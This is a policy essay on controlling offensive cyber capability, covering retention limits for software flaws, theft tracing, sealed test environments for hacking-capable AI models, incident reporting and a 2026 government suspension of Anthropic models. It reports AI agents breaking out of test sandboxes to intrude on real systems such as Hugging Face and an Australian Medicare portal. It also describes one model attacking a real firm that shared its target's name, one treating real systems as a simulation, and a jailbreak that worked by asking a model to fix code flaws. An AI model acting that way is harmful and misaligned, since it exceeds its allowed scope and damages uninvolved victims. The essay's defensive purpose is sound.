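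The board should set p, the risk it will accept, according to who would be harmed. For a flaw in a photo viewer that most hospitals use, it might accept only 1 per cent, which allows 27 days of retention at Harvard's rate. It could accept a much larger risk for a flaw in a router sold almost entirely in Iran.

A limit on each flaw doesn't keep the whole stockpile safe, though. If an agency holds 50 flaws, each until the chance that someone else finds it reaches 10 per cent, others will find five of them on average. The chance that they find none is about one in 200. If the board renews one flaw four times, the chance that someone finds it over the five periods rises from 10 to 41 per cent. The limit should therefore be an expiry date, after which the agency discloses the flaw unless the board reviews the accumulated risk and votes to renew.

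The risk of theft shortens the period further. If q is the yearly chance of a leak that exposes the flaw, the formula becomes T = ln(1 − p) / (ln(1 − r) + ln(1 − q)). With r at 12.7 per cent, p at 10 per cent and an invented q of 5 per cent, T falls from 9.3 to 6.8 months.

The time needed for repair also matters, because users are still exposed after the agency tells the vendor. If r is 50 per cent and writing and installing a patch takes eight weeks, the repair uses up the whole period, so the agency would have to disclose the flaw on the day it found it.

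These periods are much shorter than the two years that Aitel and Tait thought operators needed to make full use of a new flaw. Keeping a flaw for two years carries a 24 per cent chance of rediscovery at Harvard's rate, or 75 per cent if r is 50 per cent. The calculation overstates the danger, because some finders will be friendly and report the flaw. It also leaves out the value of the intelligence, which the board has to weigh separately.

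The result depends on r, which surely varies a great deal from flaw to flaw. Uren (2026) reports in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to rediscover some of the flaws Mythos had found. Valsorda argues that confidentiality matters less now that attackers can ask their own models. For flaws that those models can find, even eight weeks may be too long.

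Before asking to keep a flaw, an agency could run several widely available models on the same software. If one of them finds the flaw, the agency should disclose it at once, since others could find it the same way. If none does, the agency can repeat the test whenever a better model comes out. Uren expects each new release to bring another wave of discoveries, so a model's release is probably a better time for a review than the anniversary of the board's last vote. The test would cost little compared with an intelligence operation. It needs skilled testers, because it could otherwise miss flaws that an expert would find with a good harness, as Provos did when he found flaws that way.

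### When somebody may have stolen the tool

Rediscovery rates no longer matter once a thief has the exploit. The charter already requires the board to act within days if someone is exploiting a retained flaw. The Trenchant case suggests that an owner with good reason to suspect a theft should tell the vendor immediately, without waiting for an attack.

The rule would have to cover contractors as well as agencies. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools, and Williams went on selling for months. If the vendors had learned of the flaws that autumn, their patches could have made the earlier tools useless on updated devices, and the Russian broker would have had less reason to keep paying.

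Giving notice would also deprive the American government and its allies of the tools, and a sudden patch might warn the thief that investigators were close. An equities board could allow a delay of a few days to protect an arrest, but it should not allow one of many months, because the victims know nothing about the investigation and can't protect themselves.

Builders can also make thefts easier to trace. Uren describes how Elections Canada puts invented entries into each copy of its electoral lists so it can tell whose copy leaked. An exploit maker could similarly vary harmless details, such as variable names, in each customer's copy. Thieves might remove the marks, but APT31 left a meaningless window name in its copy of an NSA exploit, and researchers recognised it years later. Marked copies would have helped less against Williams, who had access to the originals. To guard against insiders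 with such access, a builder needs to require a second person's approval before anyone copies code off the network, and to keep possible suspects out of any leak investigation.

### Rules for training and running offensive models

Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argue that a company's own judgement should not be the only control on technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws. War on the Rocks adds that the NSA's leaked tools at least came from a classified programme with some accountability, whereas Mythos came from a commercial product plan. (The CIA's losses suggest that classification is not much of a guarantee.)

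After the Hugging Face intrusion, the legal scholar Kate Klonick argued, according to Lawfare, that the public focus on how capable the models are obscures the root causes and leads to policies that don't address them. The record supports her, because the rules that follow from the incidents are mostly ordinary engineering precautions, and few depend on how capable the agent is.

#### Secure the weights before training

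An unreleased model is the most valuable kind to steal, so a developer should have strong security in place before it trains a model to hack. The model's score on hacking tests, repeated at intervals during training, would be a better trigger for this rule than "offensive training", because Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking, and Moonshot saw its model's skill grow during training.

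The security level for an offensive AI model should depend on who is likely to try to steal it. A foreign intelligence service would want the best of these models, which suggests protecting them at level four or higher on RAND's five-level scale. Google DeepMind recommended level two in 2025. Moving from level two to level four would be expensive and would slow research, since fewer researchers could have access to the weights.

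#### Enforce the limits outside the model

Stuxnet's makers limited harm to bystanders by writing checks into the worm. An AI agent needs a different method because it may reinterpret its instructions. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that real systems were part of a simulation, so an instruction to respect the boundaries of the test would probably have achieved little.

The network itself should block every address that is not on a list of approved targets. The list has to identify particular machines, not just companies, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real firm that happened to share its fictional target's name. Makers of software that copies itself should build in a maximum number of copies, an expiry date and a check on the victim's identity. They should also have to justify using self-spreading software at all. Stuxnet could hardly have reached offline computers any other way, but most targets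 are online.

#### Test the barrier, then stop at the first breach

Anthropic and the firm that built its tests both failed to check that the test environment was closed off from the internet. Before each series of tests, someone outside the project could spend an hour trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Requiring this would take less effort than almost any other rule. Complete isolation takes more work because agents often need to download software, so the developer has to keep a local copy of everything they might need.

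OpenAI could already stop its agents but had no rule about when to do so. Staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop, and after the outage in July the test resumed within two days. If an agent contacts any machine outside the test, every run in that environment should halt automatically. Restarting should require approval from someone who has seen all the earlier alerts and isn't responsible for finishing the test. These rules would produce some false alarms and sometimes leave an expensive test idle for days.

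### Telling victims and investigating

OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal 84 days before the company told Services Australia. The company took 55 days to find and document the incident, and another 29 to email the agency. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have shortened the delay by 26 days, but only better monitoring could have removed most of the rest.

Existing rules mostly require reports to governments. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives its signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to tell a state agency about a critical safety incident. These reports don't help a company find out what an agent took from its servers. The developer should also contact the victim directly, confirm that a responsible person has read the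 message, and hand over the agent's activity logs. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI's first account to Australia was, so the developer must also correct them.

Independent investigation is harder to arrange. METR examined the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI's invitation and within a scope OpenAI chose. The Cyber Incident Review Board that Australia announced in May 2026 could offer an alternative. It will review significant incidents and recommend improvements, but the law forbids it to assign blame.

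Uren thinks this will make the board less effective, and compares it with the US Cyber Safety Review Board, whose report on Microsoft found a "cascade of security failures". Soon afterwards, Microsoft's chief executive told all staff that security came first. The Trump administration dismissed that board's members in January 2025. Uren prefers the rule for Australian transport accidents, where investigators may say who was at fault but nobody can use the report as evidence in court. The same arrangement would suit AI incidents. Staff could admit to ignoring an alert without giving the victim's lawyers evidence to use in court, and the public would still learn what happened.

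Investigators would need powers that METR lacked, especially to set the scope of their own investigations and to question the model involved. IAPS also wants a US bureau of cyber statistics and more government capacity to test models, since most evaluations rely on what developers report. The security company Rapid7 calls for AI developers to describe their models' capabilities in a standard form.

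### The rules applied to five cases

| Case | Rule that would have helped most | Probable effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | A time limit on retention | A patch years before WannaCry | The NSA loses a prized source |
| Williams's sales | Two-person copying, and notice to vendors on suspicion of theft | Fewer thefts; stolen tools fail on updated devices | Slower work; allies lose the tools too |
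| Coruna | Marked copies, and notice to Apple on suspicion of theft | A better chance of tracing the leak; little help for old phones | Extra work for each customer's copy |
| NotPetya | A check on each victim's identity | Far less damage outside Ukraine | Almost none, if the target really was Ukraine |
| Hugging Face | A tested barrier and an automatic stop | Probably no intrusion | Slower tests and false alarms |

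The rules would have made the most difference to EternalBlue. If the NSA began using it in about 2012, a nine-month limit would have led to disclosure by 2013, when Microsoft was still patching Windows XP. With the 21 months that RAND's lower rate allows, disclosure might have come after ordinary support for XP ended in April 2014. Either way, hospitals would have had about three years or more to install the patch. But a limit works only if the agency submits the flaw, and in those years the NSA's cases did not reach the White House. Notice on suspicion of theft would have helped less. The Shadow Brokers published their first files in August 2016, so such notice could have given users a few extra months.

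Coruna is hard to judge because its origin is still disputed. Apple had already patched one of the main flaws it exploited, so earlier disclosure would mostly have helped people who update their phones, and they were already safe from that flaw. The Cipher Brief's argument for automatic updates is convincing in this case.

NotPetya is the clearest case of these rules failing. Its makers could have confined the worm but chose not to, and no American rule could have changed that choice. Even if the NSA had disclosed both exploits early, the worm could still have spread with stolen passwords.

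The Hugging Face case shows that some of the rules impose little burden. OpenAI would have lost some time on a benchmark if it had stopped in May, when its staff first noticed that agents had reached the internet. A rule about telling victims quickly would have changed almost nothing, because OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after it detected suspicious activity on its own systems, when the intrusion was already over.

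### What governments have tried

American policy on AI models that can hack changed several times in the spring of 2026. In early May the White House was reportedly opposing Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos. Uren found this odd, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to all its customers, and Britain's AI Security Institute thought GPT-5.5 might be better than Mythos at hacking. In the same weeks the administration proposed compulsory checks before release, modelled on the approval of new medicines, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. The executive order of 2 June instead let companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models.

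Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. It issued an export-control directive suspending all access to two Anthropic models, as *Policy Pulse* reported. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and had given vetted defenders Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. After the directive, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

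The stated reason was that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, using a prompt that made it read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that competing models did this routinely, and that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

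Anthropic had a commercial interest, but on the published facts its objection is a good one, because defenders wanted the model for finding and fixing flaws. The government may have known something worse, but it published no technical threshold, and *Policy Pulse* found no appeal process. The suspension was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

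The episode did show that a government can have a closed model switched off worldwide almost at once, which is useful in a real emergency. It can't do this to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which anyone can run without a company watching. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities.

On 10 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed deadlines for federal agencies to patch exploited flaws. Agencies now calculate how urgent each patch is from how exposed the system is, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would do. In August the US government began setting up a programme for private companies to take part in offensive cyber operations, with operating procedures due by about 11 October, according to *Policy Pulse*. More companies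 would then hold offensive tools, and any of them could lose those tools as Trenchant did.

The main international effort on spyware and other commercial hacking tools is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in February 2024. It brings together governments, companies and civil society groups. Its declaration rests on four principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Precision means builders and users should avoid unintended harm, which is very close to a rule against blowback. In Paris in April 2025, more than twenty states supported a code of practice for governments that buy, use or regulate such tools.

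The code is voluntary, and Israel, where NSO Group was founded, did not join the 2024 declaration. Governments can still enforce some of it by refusing to buy from firms that sell to abusive customers or protect their tools badly. The process was designed around spyware vendors, but an AI company that rents out a hacking model is also selling an intrusion capability. It would make sense to apply the same principles to that company, including to the security of its model weights.

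### Will rivals follow?

Aitel and Tait warned that America's rivals have no comparable limits on keeping software flaws secret. This is a serious objection to strict limits on retention, because a country that discloses a flaw gives up a weapon and its rivals may not. It is a weak objection to most of the other rules. Securing model weights and sealing test environments makes a developer safer whatever rival countries do, and letting a model attack the wrong company during a benchmark test gives nobody an advantage.

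Even for retention, the objection is weaker than it was. If many people can find the same flaw, keeping it secret gives an agency a shorter advantage and leaves its own citizens exposed to more attackers. IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose strategic value for this reason.

Countries don't need identical procedures. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) wanted an international framework for every state that uses zero-days, without requiring them all to copy the American process. It noted that several European governments were already discussing disclosure by companies, but not by governments. Allies could make a modest start by agreeing on expiry dates and reviewing the flaws they share with each other, which are now exempt. They might then share fewer flaws, which the exemption is meant to prevent.

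### Checking rules about secrets

An agency can't publish a list of the flaws it keeps, so the public can't easily tell whether it obeys an expiry date. A method based on Anthropic's ledger could partly solve this. The agency could give an inspector a hash for each flaw on the day it finds the flaw. Once the flaw is disclosed, the inspector could publish how long the agency had held it.

This would reveal only the number of flaws that are still secret, which the inspector could keep confidential. An agency could still leave a flaw out of the ledger, so the inspector would need to pick some operations at random, see which exploits the operators used, and look for each one in the ledger. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who already oversees the British process, could do this. In the United States, the intelligence agencies' inspector general has staff with the necessary clearances.

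Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* likewise argues that the American process could be more transparent and accountable without giving up the government's priorities. The simplest improvement would be to publish the number of retained flaws. Rivals would learn how many flaws the NSA holds, but not which software contains them.

### Restrictions that get in defenders' way

Some rules meant to stop attackers also stop defenders. Safety filters blocked Hugging Face from analysing its own logs, and vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 under the June directive three days after they got it. Uren doubts that restricting access achieves much, since Provos found some of the same flaws with older models. He suggested that the government first measure how many flaws each release uncovers and whether vendors patch them.

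That is a good argument against relying on restricted access alone. It doesn't quite show that restrictions are useless, because Provos has expertise that most criminals lack. A few months' head start can also help a vendor, as Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest. The head start is useful only if the partners spend it patching, and it ends when comparable models become free to download.

Checking identities in advance is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme loosens the filters for customers who prove that they do security work. Developers could also approve hospitals' and companies' response teams before an attack, so that the filters don't hold them up during one. Criminals would try to get approved too, and small organisations might never apply. An emergency line whose staff could lift the filters within an hour would help organisations that hadn't applied, though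 the staff would sometimes have to decide on little evidence whether the caller was the victim or the intruder.
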